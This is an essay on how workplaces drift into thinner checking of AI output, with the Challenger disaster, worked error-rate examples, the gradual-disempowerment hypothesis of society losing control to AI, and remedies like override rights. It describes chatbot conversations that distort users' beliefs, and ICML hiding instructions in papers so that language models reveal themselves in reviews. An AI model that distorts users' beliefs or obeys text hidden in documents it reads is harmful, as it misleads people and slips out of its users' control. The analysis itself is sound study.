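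In an invented example, a hospital has AI draft its letters to family doctors, and two people read each letter. During a flu outbreak the second reader skips the short letters. Nobody complains, so she keeps skipping them. The next year her manager sees that she has time to spare and gives her the work of a colleague who has left. Nobody decided that one reader was enough, but the hospital would now have to hire someone to go back to two readers for each letter.

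Dangerous workplaces usually have several safeguards against the same accident. Rasmussen points out that this hides a gradual drift away from safety, because breaching one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold. Similarly, when two people check the same document, the second can't tell how much depends on her unless she knows how carefully the first one reads, and he may be relying on her to catch mistakes.

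One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had separately accepted heavier loads, too many passengers, tighter schedules and a changed docking procedure. Each was trying to run one part of the business efficiently, and none could see how the decisions combined. Safety campaigns counter the pressure to save money and effort, but in Rasmussen's view they work only while they last, and the pressure continues.

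Accident reports can show how shortcuts gradually lead to disaster, but not how often they do, because the reports leave out organisations that took similar shortcuts and then stopped, or never came to harm.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A joint in one of its booster rockets had failed. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint, the second serving as a backup for the first. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had seen signs of trouble for years:

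| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | A test showed that pressure opened the joint instead of closing it | A NASA engineer called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol doubted that the problem was serious |
| November 1981 | Hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a main ring on the second flight | The reviews before the next flight did not consider it |
| December 1982 | NASA reclassified the joint as having no dependable backup | NASA and Thiokol staff went on relying on the backup |
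| March 1984 | NASA predicted up to 0.090 inches of damage, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in a test | NASA accepted the risk |
| January 1985 | Four joints had problems after the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C) | An 18-page analysis became a one-page chart for top managers, without any mention of temperature |
| April 1985 | A main ring lost 0.171 inches, although a recent model had predicted at most 0.070 | NASA blamed a testing procedure and kept flying |

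NASA originally expected no damage. Once damage appeared, NASA and Thiokol kept raising the amount they considered acceptable. The commission concluded that they took growing risks apparently because they "got away with it last time".

A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. If the chance of disaster had been 4% on every flight, it would still have had a 38% chance of completing all 24.

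The successful flights did contain useful information, but managers overlooked it. On the night before the launch they compared the temperatures of only those flights on which rings had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. Across all flights the pattern was clear. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. (The commission drew the dividing line after the accident, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it was.)

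According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found from records in the National Archives that NASA's staff had consistently followed their decision procedures and still came to accept the damage. She had first thought that managers knowingly broke rules.

Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings didn't look like warnings at the time. Flights with little or no damage often followed flights with damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some incidents seemed too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed normal. Senior reviewers did not correct these impressions because they depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan's *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) reports that 150 people attended one of the reviews held before each launch. Since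 they all worked from much the same analysis, they provided far fewer than 150 independent checks.

Vaughan writes that tests kept supporting the belief in a working backup, but this account is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that staff relied on the backup long after NASA had officially declared it undependable. Following the usual procedures can't fully excuse their continued reliance on it.

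For most of those years the engineers believed the shuttle was safe enough to fly, so they weren't acting against their own judgement. That changed on the last night, when Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA managers criticised their hastily assembled data, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation without the engineers. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers didn't know that people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. The temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C).

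NASA reformed its procedures, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more people after years of accepting damage from falling foam. Vaughan found much the same pattern as before. The reforms should have stopped safety offices from getting their money from the activities they oversaw, but some still did.

### When better drafts hide a missing check

The shuttle's seals showed visible signs of trouble, but an organisation that uses AI may see none, because its drafts can improve while its checks become less thorough.

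Suppose that an office's drafts contain 1,000 errors a year. The authors miss 10% of them, and a reviewer misses 20% of what is left, so 20 errors (2%) get through. Then work piles up, and the reviewer reads only one draft in five. Of the 100 errors that the authors miss, 80 are now in drafts she never sees, and she misses 4 of the other 20. That makes 84 (8.4%), which the office's clients would probably notice. But now suppose that the office adopts an AI tool whose drafts contain only a quarter as many errors:

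| | Errors in the drafts | Left after the authors' check | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drafts, full review | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Old drafts, one in five reviewed | 1,000 | 100 | 84 |
| AI drafts, one in five reviewed | 250 | 25 | 21 |
| AI drafts, full review | 250 | 25 | 5 |

Clients see 21 errors a year instead of 20, so a manager who tracks complaints would conclude that nothing has changed. But the reviewer now catches 4 errors a year, down from 80. The manager could reasonably drop her check, since that would let through only four more errors a year.

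The danger is an unfamiliar failure, such as a new kind of mistake introduced by a software update. If the number of errors rises back to 1,000, at least 84 will get through. The new mistakes may also be harder to spot. If the authors miss half of them instead of a tenth, 420 will get through, compared with 100 if the reviewer were still reading everything.

Going back to full review may not restore the old level of safety either. The reviewer used to see 100 errors a year and now sees 5, so she gets very little practice. Suppose her skill slowly declines until she misses half of the errors she sees instead of a fifth. In normal times, the number of errors that get through each year rises only from 21 to about 23, which nobody would notice. But if the old number of errors returns and she reads everything again, 50 will get through instead of 20.

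The example assumes that the authors and the reviewer miss errors independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the reviewer was a weaker safeguard than the example suggests, and the office loses less by reducing her role. The office may also be right to use the better drafts to save her time if its errors are easy to correct. The company that doubled its code changes also reviewed a smaller share of them, and the share it had to undo did not rise, but this doesn't show how well the reduced review would work against an unfamiliar failure.

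### Air traffic controllers who changed course

Drift isn't inevitable. Vaughan compares NASA with air traffic controllers in Boston, who in 2004 moved into a new radar centre with colleagues from Manchester, New Hampshire. The controllers had new automated equipment and too few staff. The room was so large that they could no longer hear one another properly, and supervisors couldn't reach them quickly enough. The first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's more difficult airspace failed.

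Controllers had held a legal right since the 1990s to take part in designing and introducing new technology. A group of controllers, managers and union representatives rearranged the room and divided the airspace so that the Manchester controllers could take on harder work if they chose. NASA's engineers had no such right, and on the night before the Challenger launch they gave way to their managers.

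The comparison covers only two organisations, and they differ in other ways. Controllers who can't hear each other notice within minutes, whereas NASA's engineers could inspect the seals only after a flight. The controllers' legal power may have mattered less than how quickly they could see that something was wrong.

### From one organisation to a society

An organisation that drifts too far may have an accident, and then other people can investigate it and force it to change. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is about a society in which people have lost the power to do that. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue for it roughly as follows:

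1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people's interests. This is partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in more and more roles. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to competitors that don't.
3. Institutions need people less, so they have less reason to serve them. People also have less to bargain with.
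4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people, for example, can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. In the end people can no longer get their influence back.

Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. A government also has reason to educate its citizens and listen to them while it depends on their taxes and labour. If it could raise most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do either, even if the constitution stayed the same.

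The losses may not look like a disaster at first. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version in which people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and an extreme one in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Neither version requires AI systems to conspire or seek power.

The fourth step is open to doubt, because the same connections could protect people. For example, voters who still have influence can make governments regulate companies. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay defending the hypothesis, replies that people who argue this way tend to look at one institution at a time, whereas AI would make all institutions less reliant on people at once. This reply is good if AI replaces most human work, but much weaker if it replaces only some.

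### Which steps does the workplace evidence support?

| Step | What the workplace evidence adds |
|---|---|
| Organisations hand more work to AI | Mandates, workloads and competition can bring this about even when staff have doubts |
| People lose the ability to take the work back | Some staff lose practice or authority, but there is little evidence of lasting damage to skills they already had |
| Institutions need people less | Very little, since most of the organisations still need staff to use, check and answer for the tools |
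| People permanently lose influence over society | Nothing direct |

Reluctant use matters most at the first step, when people hand work to AI. They may keep doing so even when the results disappoint them, because the person who notices a problem often isn't the one who decides whether to use the tool.

Still, in much of the evidence, professionals lose influence to other people. Former naviHealth employees say its care coordinators lost influence to managers who set targets, not to the software. Employers and clients can 

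change their minds, as when the medical-device company halved its query target and Amazon closed its leaderboard. Gradual disempowerment would require managers, owners and governments to lose control as well.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, praises their argument for showing how competition can contribute to two other dangers: AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and a few people gaining too much power. The workplace evidence fits the second danger better than it fits everyone losing control. If AI systems reliably do what their owners want, the owners may keep their influence while employees lose theirs.

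The hypothesis also doesn't depend on reluctance. People could hand over their decisions gladly, and then there would be even less resistance.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The largest study of how AI use affects people's control over their own lives, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), is about private life more than work. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

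The team looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They called this disempowerment potential because a conversation seldom shows what happened afterwards. They also counted cases where users showed signs of actual harm, such as regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
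| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that users had acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health | about 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

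Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it at once. The researchers summarise one such reaction as "It wasn't me." No employer had told these users to do this.

The rates are low, but they are per conversation, not per person. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,100 a year. If severe cases of distorted reality were spread evenly, more than half of such users would have at least one case a year. The true share is surely lower, because these conversations are more common among people in distress. Signs of actual harm are probably undercounted, though, since many people who regret following advice won't tell the chatbot.

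These findings offer little support for the idea that reluctant use at work leads to disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment potential. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than usual. These users liked answers that might harm them, which is almost the opposite of using a tool against one's own judgement.

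One of the paper's examples resembles the problem at work more closely. Someone wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so she asks an AI to write her comment on a planned development. If the comment misrepresents her position and she sends it anyway, she loses a little influence over a public decision, although she could have written the comment herself. Thousands of such comments could give officials a false picture of what people want. The study doesn't show how often that happens.

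### How AI companies rely on AI

AI companies depend heavily on their own products, and a mistake their staff miss can reach everyone who uses those products. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote about 90% of the code of its programming tool, Claude Code. This figure doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code, or whether any of them would rather have written it themselves. Anthropic has also reported an eightfold increase in code from its contributors, which leaves less time to review each line unless people spend more hours on review.

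The conversation study, from Anthropic, gives a more informative account of how the researchers used AI and checked its work. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, and a stronger one rated the rest. The researchers used models because people could hardly have read 1.5 million conversations, and because they wanted to protect users' privacy. They compared the models' work with human ratings on a smaller set. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered.

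This is a sensible way to delegate, but the check is less strict than it sounds. The scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated a moderate case as mild would still count as within one level. The first model also discarded roughly one in ten relevant conversations, and no later step could recover them. Claude was also rating conversations with Claude, so it might have overlooked faults that it shares. Comparing a sample of its ratings with human ratings can reveal these oversights, as long as the human raters form their own opinions before seeing Claude's.

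### Won't markets and courts punish bad work?

If thinner checking makes a company's work worse, its customers can leave and people it has harmed can sue. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the ways people organise, resist and reverse a trend. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he considers unrealistic given how people have responded to earlier technologies.

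This objection is serious but slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and argue that companies' growing wealth would weaken it. Nurses' unions and artists' conventions already oppose some uses of AI. Jedlička expects major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. His argument makes a smooth, unnoticed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win.

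Markets and courts also correct some problems much faster than others. Companies cut back on tokenmaxxing within months, because the bills were easy to see. Bad work takes longer to punish, especially when customers can't judge it, as with a translated medical leaflet. The lawsuit over naviHealth's predictions will probably take four years to be ready for trial. A loss of skill may take the longest to notice. Rohde argues that AI's visible output hides it until something breaks and the organisation needs people who understand its systems. His paper combines other people's research and has no new data, so it supports this as a plausible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

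Competition also works less well if everyone uses the same tool. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different tool, and each tool has a 2% chance of an unfamiliar failure in any month. In a typical month, about two hospitals will have a failure, and the others can take patients from those two and learn from what happened. If all 100 use the same tool, they will all fail together once every 50 months on average. The average number of failures is the same, but when they all fail, no hospital is left to help or to show that another method works better.

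### What if AI is the better judge?

People hand decisions to others all the time, and they should often do the same with AI. If a doctor ignores a correct warning from an AI tool, the doctor's independence does nothing for the patient. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who uses satellite navigation and can no longer find her way by the stars has lost a skill, but not necessarily any control over her life.

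*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People who delegate normally keep ways to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. The paper defines them as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. A formal right to decide isn't enough to keep them in control, because they can still hold that right after losing the ability to use it. A hospital that lets AI read scans can still be in control if it can tell when the readings get worse and has another way of getting them done.

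In the office example, AI drafts with a full human review gave the best result, letting through only 5 errors. So an organisation can accept that AI does a task better and still have a person check the work. But with AI drafts, a full review catches 20 errors a year instead of the 80 it used to catch, for the same salary. If the drafts keep improving, the reviewer will catch even fewer, and paying her will look harder to justify every year. At some point it may be right to stop, but the organisation first needs to decide that it can survive an unfamiliar failure without her, not just notice that she rarely finds anything.

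### Is reluctant use just a passing stage?

As AI tools improve and people learn where they help, most of the disagreement could disappear. Reluctant use would then be a problem for only a few years, which is too short a time to change a society.

That may well happen for routine work. But disagreement can also fade because professionals have lost skill, like the report writer whose unaided work slipped to the level of her AI drafts, or because they have forgotten their objections. At NASA, staff stopped seeing damaged seals as a danger long before anyone fixed the problem.

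If an employer sets workloads and cuts reviewers while its staff still have doubts about the AI tools, the workloads will probably stay after the doubts fade. New employees will never have known anything else, and may regard one review in five as normal.

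## What helps professionals act on their own judgement?

Different pressures need different remedies. A right to refuse AI, for example, is of little use to a programmer who has to deliver twice as much code as last year. Most of the remedies have also had little testing:

| Pressure | Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates and usage targets | Judge results instead of AI use, and give staff a say | A comparison inside one law firm, plus surveys |
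| Competition | Rules that bind everyone in a field | Some enforcement, but few measurements of quality |
| Deadlines and workload | Limit how much one person checks | A long-standing legal limit in one kind of laboratory work |
| Deadlines and workload | Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments with mixed results |
| Fear of speaking up | Protected overrides and confidential reports | Decades of use in aviation, but no controlled test |

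### Judging results instead of AI use

When the medical-device company halved its query target, pointless queries fell far more than useful ones. An employer could also stop counting AI use altogether. Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* describes a relevant study by Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College. They interviewed 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services firm. They also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm that had similar work, staff numbers and pay, and the same AI tool for drafting contracts.

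In one division, the manager presented the tool to paralegals as a way to draft documents faster. They used it only for tasks they already did, and reported feeling like "just another cog in the machine". In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks they found most boring and what they had always wanted to do but never had time for. These paralegals started using the tool for legal research and case analysis, and lobbied to attend strategy meetings with the lawyers. They used it 58% more than their colleagues in the first division and experimented with it 70% more.

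Employers may need more than a better sales pitch. The second division also had formal training, weekly lunches to share tips, mentoring, and time set aside each week to explore the tool. The researchers did not assign these conditions at random, and with only two divisions, nobody can separate the effect of the pitch from that of the extra time or a better manager. Stanford MS&E's *AI's impact on workplace skill development*, an earlier account of the same case, adds that the productivity pitch made staff feel less secure in their jobs, which made them less willing to experiment.

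What employers measure also seems to matter. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Want staff to embrace AI at work?* (2026), other divisions at the firm later copied the second manager's message, which worked at first. AI use then declined in divisions that still judged paralegals mostly by how many cases they got through. The study also found that people trying to reach a token count could neglect to cross-check their work and leave errors in briefs.

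All these figures measure how much people used AI, not whether the second division's legal work was better or whether a paralegal who thought the tool did a task badly felt free to do it by hand. She probably had more freedom than her colleagues, since her manager had asked her to find uses for the tool herself.

Judging staff by their results rather than their AI use helps only if those results include quality. If a manager stops counting queries and starts counting finished cases, staff may still use AI against their own judgement to meet the workload target.

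### A say over new technology

In 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 18,000 American workers for *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*. It found that 55% had less influence over which technologies their workplace adopted than they thought they should. Only 37% had some or a lot of influence, while 71% thought they and their colleagues should have that much.

Among employees with a lot of influence, 58% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 24% of those with none. People with influence tend to have better jobs in other ways, so influence may explain only part of that gap. The same problem affects comparisons between AI users and non-users. Gallup repeated the study in early 2026 with 17,874 workers, and *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026) reports that AI use is more common in the better jobs.

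The question also covered all new technology, not just AI, and a satisfied employee doesn't necessarily do better work. The Boston air traffic controllers are a better example of what workers can achieve when they have a say, because they had a legal right to take part and used it to rearrange a control room that wasn't working.

### Rules that bind competitors too

If a rule on AI applies to all of a professional's competitors, she no longer has to choose between her income and her standards.

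The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, won rules on AI in 2023 after a strike of 148 days. Under its agreement with the major studios, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may use it if the studio consents. The studio has to tell a writer if any material it gives her came from AI. AI text doesn't count as literary material, so a writer who rewrites it doesn't lose credit. The union can take a studio that breaks these terms to arbitration.

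The first guarantee is the opposite of an AI mandate, and because all the major studios signed, none can gain an advantage over the others by imposing one. But the agreement can't stop a writer with a short deadline from using AI secretly, and it covers only work under the union's contract. It also ran only until 1 May 2026, and unlike a law, this kind of protection has to be renegotiated in each new round of bargaining.

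Some American nurses' contracts say that technology should support clinical judgement and not replace it, and some give nurses a role in choosing new systems. A nurse can file a grievance if her hospital breaks such a clause, and an arbitrator can eventually rule on it. But arbitrators generally expect employees to follow a disputed order first and complain afterwards, unless the order is illegal or puts someone in serious danger. A nurse who objects to a computer-generated staffing score would usually have to work the shift before anyone decided whether she was right.

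Governments can set rules for a whole industry. Since January 2024, Medicare has required the private insurers that run its plans to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. In February, the agency that runs Medicare explained that insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't stop paying because of the prediction alone. The rule's effect is hard to tell because UnitedHealth, for one, says its staff had already stopped using nH Predict for admission requests before the rule took effect.

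Professional bodies mostly regulate how their members check AI output. In *Formal Opinion 512* (2024), the American Bar Association advised lawyers to verify AI output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. The association can't punish anyone itself, so courts and state disciplinary bodies handle enforcement, usually after a false citation has reached a judge. Charlotin's database of such cases has kept growing since the opinion was issued.

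The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading AI research conference, took a stricter approach in 2026. Some of its peer reviewers had chosen or accepted a rule against using language models. The organisers hid instructions in the papers under review that would make a language model insert certain phrases into a review. They then rejected nearly 500 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. The check caught only the most careless use, since it would have missed a reviewer who read the paper herself and asked a chatbot to write up her notes. Even so, it made the rule far more credible than a promise would have.

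Binding rules help professionals only if each of them keeps using the tools because the others do, even though they would all prefer to stop. A ban can also harm clients who would be happy with cheaper work.

### Limiting how much one person checks

At the company that doubled its code changes, human reviewers commented on a smaller share of them. Reviewers at other firms seem to have resisted more. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. As a result, the programmers' higher productivity did not fully translate into more finished software.

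A manager could see slow review as waste and tell reviewers to hurry. A limit on each reviewer's load would prevent that, so the firm would have to hire more reviewers, automate some checks or submit less code. Chen and Stratton did not test such a limit.

For decades, American laboratories have had to limit how many cervical smears a technician examines in a day. Technicians look for a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones, and in the 1980s journalists found laboratories where they worked far too fast. Federal rules now allow a technician at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours of work. The laboratory must set a lower limit for anyone whose performance calls for it and review each person's limit every six months. Employers may not use the maximum as a performance target.

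Later, machines began to pick out the parts of each slide that a technician should examine. Regulators counted a slide as half if she examined only those parts, which raised the maximum to 200 slides a day. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that accuracy fell significantly when technicians using one of these machines examined more than 100 slides a day. The regulators had assumed that automation saved more effort than it did, and employers could easily make the same mistake about people who check AI drafts.

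A limit has a drawback that everyone can see. If a reviewer may check 20 changes a week and receives 40, the other 20 have to wait or go to someone else. A delay is acceptable for most software but could be dangerous for hospital scans, so a hospital would need someone to decide which patients can wait.

Employers can instead reserve time for work that people drop when they are busy. The paralegals had weekly time to learn their tool, and the FAA advises airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Neither example shows how reserving time only for checking AI output affects quality.

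### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Even experts find it hard to ignore an answer they have already seen. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

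One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a partly unreliable AI. Some participants decided before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy thinking hard about problems.

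Results were less encouraging in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment in which Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with an AI. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

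The researchers were surprised to find that giving a provisional answer did not make the task take longer, but it may in other settings. If a breast radiologist with 100 patients a day needs an extra 30 seconds to record each first opinion, she loses 50 minutes. For written work, the extra time depends on what people have to record. Someone who has to write a whole report before seeing the AI's draft saves no time, but she could note her main conclusions in five minutes and check whether the draft matches them.

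Recording staff's views before they see the score would also help managers. In Allegheny, managers couldn't see real disagreement from the override rate because staff thought they should keep it low. With a first answer on record, managers can compare it with both the score and the final decision, and find out how often staff change their minds. Staff will answer honestly only if nobody gets into trouble for a first answer that differs from the tool's.

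### Reporting problems without fear

Aviation's confidential reporting system grew out of a failure to share a warning. On 1 December 1974, a TWA aircraft heading for Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. They reported it to their company, but pilots at other airlines never heard about it.

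The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts can call whoever filed a report to ask questions. They then remove anything that would identify that person and warn others about hazards.

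Three features of a reporting system matter for AI at work: the recipient is independent of the reporter's employer, the reporter has some protection from punishment, and other organisations learn from the reports. Allegheny's override form had none of these features and went to the agency that ran the tool. A system with these features for hospital alerts would send nurses' reports to a body that neither employs them nor sells the software, and that could warn other hospitals using the same product.

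There has been no controlled test of the aviation reporting system, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Nor does a report change anything on the day, so a nurse who thinks a protocol will harm her patient needs the power to stop it at once and a promise that she won't be punished if she acted reasonably but was wrong. Even that may not be enough, since airline crews rarely abandoned unsafe landings despite such promises.

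### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to making override a legal requirement. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many that help select job applicants, assess credit or diagnose patients. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two qualified people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

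Article 26 also requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement for authority could matter a great deal to someone in the position of the Allegheny supervisors, who could override a score but feared the consequences. Regulators can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

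The weakest part of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is probably its provision on awareness of automation bias, since training and instructions did not prevent this bias in people using older automation. The Act also doesn't limit how many cases one overseer may handle, so an employer could give that person full authority but only three minutes per case. Most of the office work and programming in which people report using AI reluctantly isn't classed as high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

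These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Evidence about their effects is therefore at least a year away.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

A right to override an AI tool improves decisions only if professionals use it well. Suppose a tool answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A professional overrides it 180 times, correcting 60 wrong answers and spoiling 120 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If she had overridden it only 90 times, correcting the same 60 and spoiling 30, accuracy would have risen to 93%. On yes-or-no questions, overriding raises accuracy if she is right in more than half of the cases she overrides.

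Large studies suggest that many people do worse when they override an algorithm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. People hired with the help of the test stayed about 15% longer, but managers who more often went against its ranking hired people who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges deciding whether to keep defendants in jail before trial. When they overrode an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

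*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

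These experiments predate mid-2023, and today's tools are far more capable. For tasks at which AI has since overtaken people, letting professionals freely override the tool probably lowers accuracy more than it used to. A hospital also can't always know in advance whether the doctor or the tool is better for a particular kind of patient, so it may not be able to choose the better one, as the comparison assumes it can.

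Organisations sometimes offer override rights for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Harvard D3 describes a proposal by Narayandas and Zhang to combine new technology with override rights and other safeguards for managers' authority, so that managers can approve the technology without feeling diminished. This could make a good tool easier to introduce, but when override rights exist to win consent, organisations may not check whether they improve decisions.

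A limited right to change an AI tool's output may be enough to help professionals act on their own judgement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its answers, and that they cared little how much they could adjust them. Those who could adjust the model's answers also forecast better than people who had to choose between using the model unchanged and not using it.

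Accuracy is also the wrong measure when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. If missing a tumour does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan, a radiologist should override an all-clear whenever she thinks the chance of a tumour is above about 5%. Her patients would then be better off even though most of her overrides would turn out to be wrong. So a hospital could let any radiologist order a further scan on her own authority, but ask her to get a second opinion before dismissing a tool's warning.

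The results of the best judges in the bail study suggest another approach, finding out whose overrides help and in which cases. Professionals would need to learn how their overrides turned out. But if managers used those results to rank them, professionals might go back to agreeing with the tool, as supervisors did in Allegheny. It would be safer to share the results only with the professional herself, or with a colleague who has no say over her pay.
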